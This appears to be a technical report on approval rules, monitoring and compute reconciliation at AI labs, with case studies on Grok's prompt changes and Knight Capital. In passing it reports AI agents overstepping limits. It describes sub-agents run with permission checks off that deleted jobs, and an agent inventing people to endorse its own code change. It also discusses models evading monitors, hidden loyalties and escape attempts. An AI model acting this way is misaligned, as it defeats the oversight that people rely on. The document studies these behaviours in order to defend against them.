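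In the example, the tests include 2,000 questions about medicines, of which 400 involve a dangerous dose or combination. The new line cuts needless referrals to a doctor from 70 percent of answers to 8 percent. But the model now gives the necessary warning in 88 percent of the dangerous cases, down from 97 percent. If the engineer had tested only the kinds of questions that users complained about, the edit would have looked like a pure improvement. The approver rejects the edit, and the engineer adds "and always warn about dangerous doses and combinations." Because the text has changed, software repeats all the tests and the approver reads the new results.

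Releasing the edit to 1 percent of users limits the harm from anything the tests missed, but also makes that harm harder to detect. Suppose the service receives 100 million requests a day, one in 500 of them is about medicines, and the new prompt causes a dangerous answer to one in 200 of those. A full release would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers a day, while a 1 percent release would produce about 10 among roughly 1 million requests.

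| | 1% of users | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about medicines each day | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Dangerous answers each day | 10 | 1,000 |
| User reports, if users report one dangerous answer in 50 | One every five days | 20 a day |

A three-day trial could end without any complaints, so software should grade all 2,000 answers, compare them with a similar sample from users who still have the old prompt, and stop the release if the difference exceeds a limit the approver agreed to. Comparing answers from the same day keeps the lab from mistaking the effect of a news story about a medicine for an effect of the edit.

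### Three changes to Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on its own site and replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Changes to its instructions caused three incidents in six months, and most of what outsiders know about their causes comes from xAI.

In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin then confirmed the instruction. He said that an employee had made the change believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

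Outsiders could see the instruction, but only xAI could say who added it and why. eWeek reports that code reviewers missed the change, which is hard to reconcile with an employee making it without asking anyone. It is therefore unclear whether xAI did not require a review or had one that failed. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, because xAI lets users see the prompts. Seeing the prompts helped people find the change, but only after it had begun to affect answers.

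On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says this went on for several hours. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had made an unauthorized change to the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

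Many users saw the replies, but xAI's own statement is the only source for the claims that the edit was unauthorized and that it circumvented review. VentureBeat points out that the company named nobody and did not explain how the change got past the approval process.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from members of Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

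xAI blamed a different change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update unexpectedly brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Musk had earlier said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Outsiders confirmed the posts and the weekend edit, but not which change caused the posts.

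The New York Times found independent evidence that edits like these change Grok's answers. It asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Instructions such as "be politically incorrect" moved the answers to the right, especially on government and economics. xAI could have run a similar test before releasing each prompt.

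### What became of xAI's promises

xAI promised three remedies in May:

- **Publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.** xAI did this at once, and Newsday quoted from the published prompts in its report on the incident. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute still described xAI as publishing them regularly. Publication may since have lapsed. SourcePulse, which tracks open-source projects, showed no update for six months as of late May 2026, although such trackers can be wrong. In April 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.
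- **Add checks so that employees cannot change the prompt without review.** In their July letter, the members of Congress asked which checks xAI had introduced and requested an answer by 11 August 2025. It is unclear whether xAI replied, and no outsider appears to have confirmed that the checks exist.
- **Set up a monitoring team that works day and night.** This also lacks outside confirmation. If the team existed in July, it either did not notice the posts quickly or could not switch the bot off.

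After the July incident, xAI said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system, and that it would publish the new prompt. It published further prompt changes in mid-July, which Willison (2025) linked to. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Outsiders cannot inspect the code to verify the other repairs.

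In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the history of xAI's published prompts was also missing one instruction that xAI blamed for the July posts. He recommends that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. A lab's own approvers also need a copy that updates this way, since otherwise they may be comparing a new prompt with one that is no longer running.

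A review process fails if an unreviewed route to production remains. In May, by xAI's account, somebody used such a route despite an existing review process. In July, if xAI's explanation is right, a code update activated old instructions without anyone evading review, and a reviewer who compared only the prompt files might have seen no difference. A lab should therefore list every place where text can enter the model's input, including old files and the code that assembles the prompt. It should apply the same check to all of them and test each one, as it does with routes to its chips.

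### Knight Capital's eighth server

Old code also caused one of the most expensive software failures in finance. Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012, it updated the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The following account comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

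The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers in stages over several days, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician reviewed the installation, and no written procedure required a review.

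On 1 August, orders that used the flag began to arrive. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it another $12 million.

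The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server and averted the loss. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is specific and plausible. The second person has to check what each server is running, because someone who reviewed only the new code could have correctly approved it, since it worked on seven servers. At an AI lab with thousands of servers, software should compare the hash of each server's running configuration with that of the approved version and stop the release if any differs.

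Knight's staged installation gave it little protection. The trading programme that the code was written for did not open until 1 August, so the servers probably received no orders before then that could have revealed the fault. A staged release tests a change only on the requests that arrive during each stage. For example, an August trial of a prompt edit about tax returns may reveal very little, so the lab should also send test questions through the live service.

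Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. A lab's monitoring would have the same weakness if a failed test only sent an email.

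### When one person may roll back

Knight's staff made matters worse when they tried to undo the release. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which restored the old code, but orders with the reused flag kept arriving. In the old code that flag triggered Power Peg, so it started on those servers too.

A lab should still let one person roll back a production change. Somebody has already approved the earlier version, and each minute spent looking for an approver exposes more users to the fault. But this permission needs three limits:

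1. **The rollback restores a whole configuration.** Software should bring back the prompt, settings, serving code and flags that ran together. The lab should practise this on a few servers before the full release.
2. **The earlier version is still approved.** A prompt from last winter may have a fault that the lab has since repaired. The software could offer only configurations from the last 30 days and exclude any that their owners have withdrawn.
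3. **The rollback does not weaken a safeguard.** If Tuesday's release made a safety classifier stricter, restoring Monday's configuration would make it more permissive. That needs the same approval as any other change that weakens a classifier.

If these limits rule out a rollback, one person should be able to switch off the affected feature, unless that feature is a safeguard. Switching it off disrupts users more than a rollback would, but it adds no unreviewed content.

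### Urgent changes and the emergency override

Rolling back may not fix a fault that the earlier version also has. In July 2025, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Restoring an older prompt would not have removed the meme from the web. xAI changed the prompt instead.

New wording of this kind still needs a second person's approval, because people are more likely to make mistakes when they write in a hurry, but the lab can shorten the procedure. An on-call approver could read the complete comparison of the old and new wording while software runs a small set of safety tests. Together, these might take 15 minutes. The full tests would follow within a day.

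| Urgent action | Who can take it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature that is not a safeguard | One on-call engineer | An approver agrees before it goes back on |
| Restore a recent approved configuration, within the three limits | One on-call engineer | A colleague reviews it the next working day |
| Release new text or settings | The requester and an on-call approver | Full tests within a day |
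| Release new text or settings when nobody can approve them in time | One on-call engineer, under the emergency override | Automatic expiry and a full review |

A lab should allow an engineer to use the emergency override to release a change without the required approval only if the approval software is down or no approver answers within a set time, and if neither a rollback nor a shutdown would be an acceptable way to deal with the problem. The engineer would record the reason and the exact text of the change before releasing it, and software would immediately alert the service's owner and the security team.

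Because the override lets one person release unreviewed content to users, it should cover only changes that the lab can reverse within minutes. It should never permit new weights, new tools, weaker safeguards or special treatment for one customer. Those changes can wait for two approvers while the affected feature is off.

A two-hour limit would usually give the lab time to find an approver. If nobody approves the new text by then, software restores the last approved configuration, or switches the feature off if that configuration has the fault. The engineer who used the override should not be able to renew it, since repeated renewals would amount to a permanent exemption.

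Someone who took no part in the emergency should review the override by the end of the next working day. The reviewer should compare the recorded text with what ran, read a sample of the answers it produced, and judge whether waiting would have done more harm. The reviewer should also find out why no approver was available. If one team uses the override several times a month, it probably needs more approvers on call.

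The review must cover more than the fault that caused the emergency. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to the system involved but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A lab that repairs one chatbot's prompt should check whether its other services use the same text or release software.

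## Requests and reviews made by AI agents

An engineer who proposes a prompt edit or a training job may have had an AI agent write it. An approval rule still works if a second person reads the result, but agents produce much more for that person to read, so a lab may be tempted to have other agents review it instead.

Anthropic's figures on its use of agents are self-reported. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used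 internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites a company blog post.

If each day one in 100 of those agents submitted a job that needed approval, and each review took 15 minutes, approvers would need 75 hours a day between them, about twice the workload in the earlier example of a whole lab.

### Tying each agent to a person

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, describes an incident with agents that nobody was tracking. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents, which are agents that work for another agent, with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents, so staff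 discovered the problem only from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record with which to confirm this.

A lab can make agents traceable, and keep them from serving as a second party, with a few identity rules:

- Every agent has its own credential, which names a responsible person, the model version and any agent that started it. A sub-agent has the same responsible person as its parent and never has more permissions.
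- An agent and its operator count as one party, so neither can approve the other's request.
- Two agents run by the same person also count as one party, even if one writes a job and the other has instructions to criticise it.
- No agent can use an approver's signing key. The device that holds the key should require a physical touch for each signature, so that an agent working on the approver's computer cannot sign.
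- If the responsible person leaves the company, the agent stops until somebody else takes it over.

These rules are harder to apply to shared agents. Suppose Bob maintains his team's agent and Alice tells it to submit a job. Bob should not approve that job if he can change the agent's instructions without review, because he may have influenced the request. But disqualifying everyone who ever edited those instructions could leave the team without an approver. A reasonable compromise is to disqualify only the person who assigned the task and anyone who can change the agent without review.

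| Who makes the request | Who reviews it | Does it meet a two-person rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent | Alice | No |
| Alice's agent | A second agent that Alice runs | No |
| Alice's agent | Bob, who reads the request | Yes |
| Alice's agent | Bob's agent, while Bob reads nothing | No, because only one person has considered it |
| A shared agent, on Alice's instructions | Bob, who can change the agent alone | No |

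The lab also has to verify that the second person exists. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent invented other people to support its own proposed code change (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). A lab should therefore accept approvals only from accounts it has issued to staff whose identity it has checked, and should never count a supportive comment as an approval.

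### Different operators, same model

The fourth row of the table is the hardest to settle. Alice and Bob are different people, and a thief who took over Alice's account would not control Bob's agent. A lab that cared only about stolen accounts might therefore accept the review from Bob's agent. But if both agents run on the same model, the reviewer may overlook faults that the writer introduced. A model with a secret loyalty could even write a harmful change for Alice and approve it for Bob.

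*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examines how much a different model adds to the review of AI-written work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. However, this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the Claude model. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, and excluded one set whose origin was uncertain.

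Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that having a different model review code can also make the code worse. They gave two models 116 programming problems and let a reviewer rewrite each solution without running it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Repaired | Broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
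| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |

The stronger writer was also the more useful reviewer, which suggests that skill matters at least as much as difference. A reviewer that could only accept or refuse would not have broken the 13 programs, though it might have delayed them.

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, especially if they came from the same company or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Shared errors may therefore become a bigger problem as models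 improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 questions. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the actual outcome. A surprising event gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction, so even forecasters with nothing in common would show some correlation. It would therefore be wrong to use these figures unadjusted in the earlier formula for approvers who miss the same bad requests.

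A lab should still prefer a reviewer model that differs from the writer, if it is good enough. Sending unreleased training code to a competitor's service would create a new security risk, so the lab might have to run a capable open-weight model on its own machines. The lab should test any reviewer on faults planted in its own code and job requests, since skill at programming contests may not carry over. Even a reviewer that passes should not count as the second approver, because passing shows only that it catches faults like the ones in the test.

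### Summarizing, blocking and approving

AI can take three roles in review, and its mistakes have different consequences in each.

| Role | If the AI misses a problem | If the AI raises a false alarm | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes a request for a human | The approver may never look at the problem | The approver wastes a few minutes | Long requests, with the original beside the summary |
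| Blocks suspicious requests | The request continues to whatever human review the rule requires | An honest request waits | Every request, including those below the approval threshold |
| Approves alone | The request takes effect | An honest request waits or goes to a human | Only work for which the rule requires no second person |

A summary is the least powerful of the three but can still mislead. The agent that wrote a job should not write the only description the approver reads. The approver should also see the request fields that software filled in directly from the job.

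Blocking requests is the most useful role for an AI reviewer because it can add a check without removing an existing one. In the cluster described earlier, 4,900 of the 5,000 daily jobs were too small to fall under the size rule. An AI reviewer could read all 4,900. If it held 1 percent of them, people would have 49 more jobs to examine each day, which would take about 12 hours in total.

The benefit disappears if approvers become less careful because an AI has already looked. Suppose an approver misses 30 percent of bad requests and an AI that can block requests misses 40 percent. If their errors are independent, only 12 percent of bad requests get past both. But if the approver starts to trust the AI and misses 75 percent, the share that gets past both rises to 30 percent, the same as with no AI. A lab should measure how often the pair misses planted faults, not just how often the AI does.

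Anthropic already uses AI to block actions. Mint reports that every action by agents on that internal platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. These figures don't show how accurate the monitor was, because they don't include how many blocked actions were harmless or how many harmful ones it let through. A separate classifier covers test environments. Anthropic says that when this classifier detects a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

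Anthropic also automatically reviews infrastructure code changes before they merge, which matters for an approval rule because such code can include the scheduler's settings and network restrictions. More generally, a Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is valuable because engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

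Anthropic says its engineers direct and review the code that Claude writes. Under the identity rules above, an engineer who does both is checking his own request. If the only other reviewer is another instance of Claude, the change still lacks a second human approval.

### Review after a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how review can change when AI writes most of the code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

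| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to the developers' use of AI. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so this estimate is uncertain. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

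Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is a poor measure of malicious changes, because developers revert a change after noticing something wrong with it, and a well-hidden fault could remain in the code for years. He and colleagues warn that data on merges and reverts also leaves out incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

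Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share without any human review rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the number of pull requests that no second person had reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. If an AI lab counted automated reviews as second approvals, its records could show nearly full compliance while people read less and less of the code.

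The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use had a review from a person other than the author, and this rate stayed steady throughout the study period. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. This suggests a few prolific contributors account for much of the difference, so a lab should look at review rates for each person as well as the average. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

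### Four safeguards and the meaning of human approval

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they recommended four safeguards for AI developers:

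1. Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even as AI takes over that work.
2. Have robust tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorized training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.
3. Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
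4. Have enough security to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

The first two should be in place before agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when giving up agents would reduce a lab's productivity more than dismissing half its engineers and researchers would. The other two should be in place before agents can rapidly improve AI to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and human help.

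Anthropic may already have passed the first threshold. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. If that estimate is right, giving up AI would reduce their output by three-quarters, probably more than losing half the staff would. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but a gain of slightly more than two times might be enough to pass the threshold.

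The second safeguard overlaps most with an approval rule. A scheduler can refuse an agent's unapproved training run, and job limits can cap what the agent uses. But Clymer and colleagues also worry about an agent that uses compute meant for ordinary experiments to study how to evade its monitors. That job could have a valid approval and stay within its limits. Detecting it requires comparing what the agent does with the purpose stated in the approved request. They add that detection tools must withstand models that try to subvert them, and that a lab needs a plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents.

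Clymer and colleagues also advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI. This is a strong argument against making AI the sole approver of frontier runs, since a model could use that role to hide its own faults.

The paper does not define meaningful approval, but a lab could start with tests that an approver can fail. It could check whether approvers have enough time for each request. Somebody who approves 120 requests in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which is too little for a large training run. The lab could also pick a few approvals at random each week and ask the approver to explain, without help from AI, what the job would change and what evidence would have led them to refuse it. Finally, it could insert harmless test requests with known faults, make sure the scheduler never starts them, and count how many the approvers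 catch.

How much an approver must understand is still a matter of judgement. Nobody can follow every step an agent took over several days, and requiring it would remove most of the benefit of using agents. For a small experiment in isolated storage, the approver probably needs to know only the data, the permissions and the limits. For a change to safety training or to the approval software, at least two people should be able to explain what the new code does and why it is needed. If only the agent can explain it, the lab should break the change into smaller parts or leave the old code in place.

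## Checking that nothing ran without approval

Approvers can only review jobs that reach them. To find jobs that ran without reaching them, a lab needs reconciliation, which means checking two independent records, such as compute used and compute approved, for mismatches. The records need to be independent because if the scheduler supplied both, a job that bypassed it would appear in neither.

### Bills, chip telemetry and power meters

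A cloud provider's bill comes from another company, so an employee of the lab cannot alter it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that providers' existing data can probably show how much compute a workload used and whether it was training or inference. But a bill for reserved chips is the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so the lab should also ask the provider for each machine's hourly usage. A lab that moves into its own data centres loses this outside record.

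Telemetry, each chip's readings of its activity, temperature and power, is more detailed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used such readings to separate training from other work without slowing the chips. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current chips expose little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that resourceful adversaries can modify the chips. The lab should send the readings straight to storage that cluster administrators cannot edit.

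A power meter on each server's supply is separate from the chips and their software. It can show that chips are busy in a server where the scheduler lists no job, but not what they are doing.

### A month with 0.2 million hours left over

Suppose the meters record 10.0 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, equal to about 13,900 chips running constantly. Jobs with recorded approvals, including the public service under its standing approval, used 9.2 million. Jobs below the approval threshold used 0.6 million. That leaves 0.2 million, or 2 percent, unaccounted for.

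These figures must count the hours that approved runs used, not the hours they were allowed. If requesters typically ask for a 20 percent margin, the approved limits would add up to about 11 million hours, and the gap would disappear. The lab should also match individual chips and hours before it compares totals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a fault that credited 100,000 extra hours to an approved run would hide 100,000 unapproved hours elsewhere.

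On H100s at 40 percent utilization, 200,000 hours would provide about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU's general-purpose threshold. The gap is more likely to have several causes, as in this illustration:

| Cause | Accelerator-hours | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians tested hardware outside the scheduler | 70,000 | Maintenance tickets name the same machines and times |
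| Crashed jobs left their chips busy | 50,000 | Telemetry shows a program still running after the scheduler recorded its end |
| Approvals carried an old project name | 40,000 | The hashes of the jobs and approvals match |
| The two systems assigned jobs at the end of the month to different months | 20,000 | Next month's records show the opposite difference |
| Staff used a newly rented cluster that nobody had connected to the approval check | 15,000 | The bill lists machines that the scheduler does not |
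| Unknown | 5,000 | None |

The rented cluster is the most serious of the known causes, because anyone with an account there could have started a large job without approval. The 5,000 unexplained hours are only 0.05 percent of the month's use, but they should be investigated because they could cover 1,250 fine-tuning jobs of four accelerator-hours each. Somebody other than the cluster's administrators should confirm all the explanations, since an administrator could label any unapproved job a "hardware test".

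The lab should also check the 0.6 million hours below the threshold by recalculating the rolling totals from the metered hours, in case the scheduler failed to add some jobs together.

### The smallest run a lab can detect

Suppose the comparison has a standard error of 0.5 percent, or 50,000 accelerator-hours a month, and the lab investigates whenever the unexplained amount is at least two standard errors, or 100,000 hours, above its normal level. An unapproved run of exactly 100,000 hours would trigger an investigation only half the time. A run would have to use 200,000 hours to trigger one about 98 percent of the time, yet the three-tier rule requires two approvers for any job above 100,000 hours.

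Comparing smaller amounts lowers this limit but produces more false alarms:

| Comparison | Hours in each comparison | Run the lab would catch 98% of the time | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lab, monthly | 10 million | 200,000 hours | 0.02 |
| Each of ten clusters, monthly | 1 million | 20,000 hours in one cluster | 0.2 |
| Each of ten clusters, daily | 33,333 | 667 hours in one cluster on one day | 7 |

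The table uses the same percentage error at every scale, which is optimistic because random errors average out less over small amounts. Dividing the data does not remove a consistent error, such as a meter that always reads 1 percent low.

Even the daily comparison can miss small jobs. Twenty chips running for a month in one cluster would use 480 chip-hours a day and 14,400 in all, below both cluster limits. To find such jobs, the lab has to match every busy chip with a job in the scheduler instead of comparing totals.

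### What compute accounting proposes

Compute accounting is a harder version of this problem, because one country has to check another's data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest three ways for an inspector to check that declared clusters have no large undeclared uses:

- Count the hours when chips were active, and calculate how many the declared work should have needed.
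- Estimate the number of operations from measurements such as power draw.
- Check that each chip's physical signature, such as its pattern of power draw, matches the declared work.

The calculation in the first method depends on utilization, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. The training run in the earlier example needs 6 × 10²² FLOP, which should take about 33,700 accelerator-hours on H100s at 50 percent utilization. If the inspector assumes 50 percent but an honest operator reaches only 40, the run takes 42,100 hours and the operator cannot account for 8,400 of them. If the inspector assumes 40 percent and the operator reaches 50, the operator can hide 8,400 hours of other work. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high utilization and help honest operators reach it.

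They add that many of the technologies they discuss have not yet been built or stress-tested. They consider runs that use thousands of chips for several months, so compute accounting would not catch a four-hour fine-tuning job.

Two related proposals would produce better evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests verified receipts for every workload, which together would have to account for a data centre's total capacity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

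### What experiments have demonstrated

The experiments so far are much smaller. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used the power draw of a single H200 chip to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work, with 97 percent accuracy on models the classifier was not trained on.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the signature method on one H200 with a small model. The monitor learned only the permitted work, which was inference and idling, and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 13,900 chips had the same false alarm rate, the lab would get about 38,000 false alarms a day.

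Measuring how much computation ran is harder than recognising its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a power reading could miss. In the worst case, this was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity (the figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format). With the most additional restrictions and information, it fell to 5.9 percent. On a cluster with a capacity of 10 million accelerator-hours a month, that would still be 590,000 accelerator-hours at full speed, almost three times the gap in the example.

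These studies assume an operator who controls the machines and wants to deceive the inspector. A lab checking its own employees can also repeat part of an approved job, which Scher and Thiergart suggest doing to confirm that declared work happened. For example, each month the lab could choose a few jobs at random, rerun an hour of each from its saved weights, code and data, and compare the results with the originals, allowing for small numerical differences. This would test whether a job did what its request described, which counting hours can't do.

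Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 percent of records are false. The same checks would be much less likely to find one particular bad job.

### Comparing approved versions with running servers

For production changes, the lab compares the approved version of all eleven parts of a service with what each server runs. The list of servers should come from the network, because a forgotten server may be missing from the release records.

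Suppose the release records list 4,000 servers, but network logs show that 4,003 answered users' requests. Of the 4,000, 3,998 match the approved configuration, one still has last week's system prompt, and one has a feature flag that nobody approved. The lab should examine the three unlisted servers first, since nobody knows what they run. The old prompt matters too, because a comparison that looked only for unapproved changes could miss an approved fix that was never installed, like the update missing from Knight Capital's eighth server.

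A server may misreport its own version, so the lab also needs evidence from the model's outputs. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that checks whether production outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, and this has revealed one rare and harmless integrity fault. The roadmap gives no error rate for the prototype. Most production changes don't alter the weights, so the lab would still have to compare configurations to detect them.

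### Anthropic's goal of "eyes on everything"

The same roadmap includes a goal close to full reconciliation, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to keep comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. It also wants to detect whether insiders, attackers or models have manipulated its training.

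The goal was still open in late November 2026. Its wording and date had not changed since the May version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and Anthropic had reported no progress on it in the list of updates. Anthropic moves goals to a page called *Previous goals* once it has completed or meaningfully modified them. In October it moved a goal on testing its safeguards, which it had completed almost three months early. The lack of an update therefore doesn't show that the records project is late.

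According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said in its October filing with the SEC that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour by models.

It may be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal. The title refers only to "moving toward" this state, and the public version does not define "critical" or set a percentage of activity to cover. Anthropic could help by publishing the share of metered compute that its central records account for. Those records would also need protection from the people whose activity they cover, so no single administrator should be able to delete entries or change what the AI looks for.

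### A monthly test programme

A reconciliation that finds nothing may be broken. Kimpson's monitor failed this way when it was set up with flawed recordings. It missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work, so it appeared to work perfectly. Testing it on known training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17 percent of that training, while the working version flagged all of it.

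Trial requests can test whether the scheduler enforces approvals. Every week, software should submit harmless jobs that only print the date: one with no approval, one with an expired approval, one with an approval for a different dataset, and one signed only by the requester. The scheduler should refuse them all.

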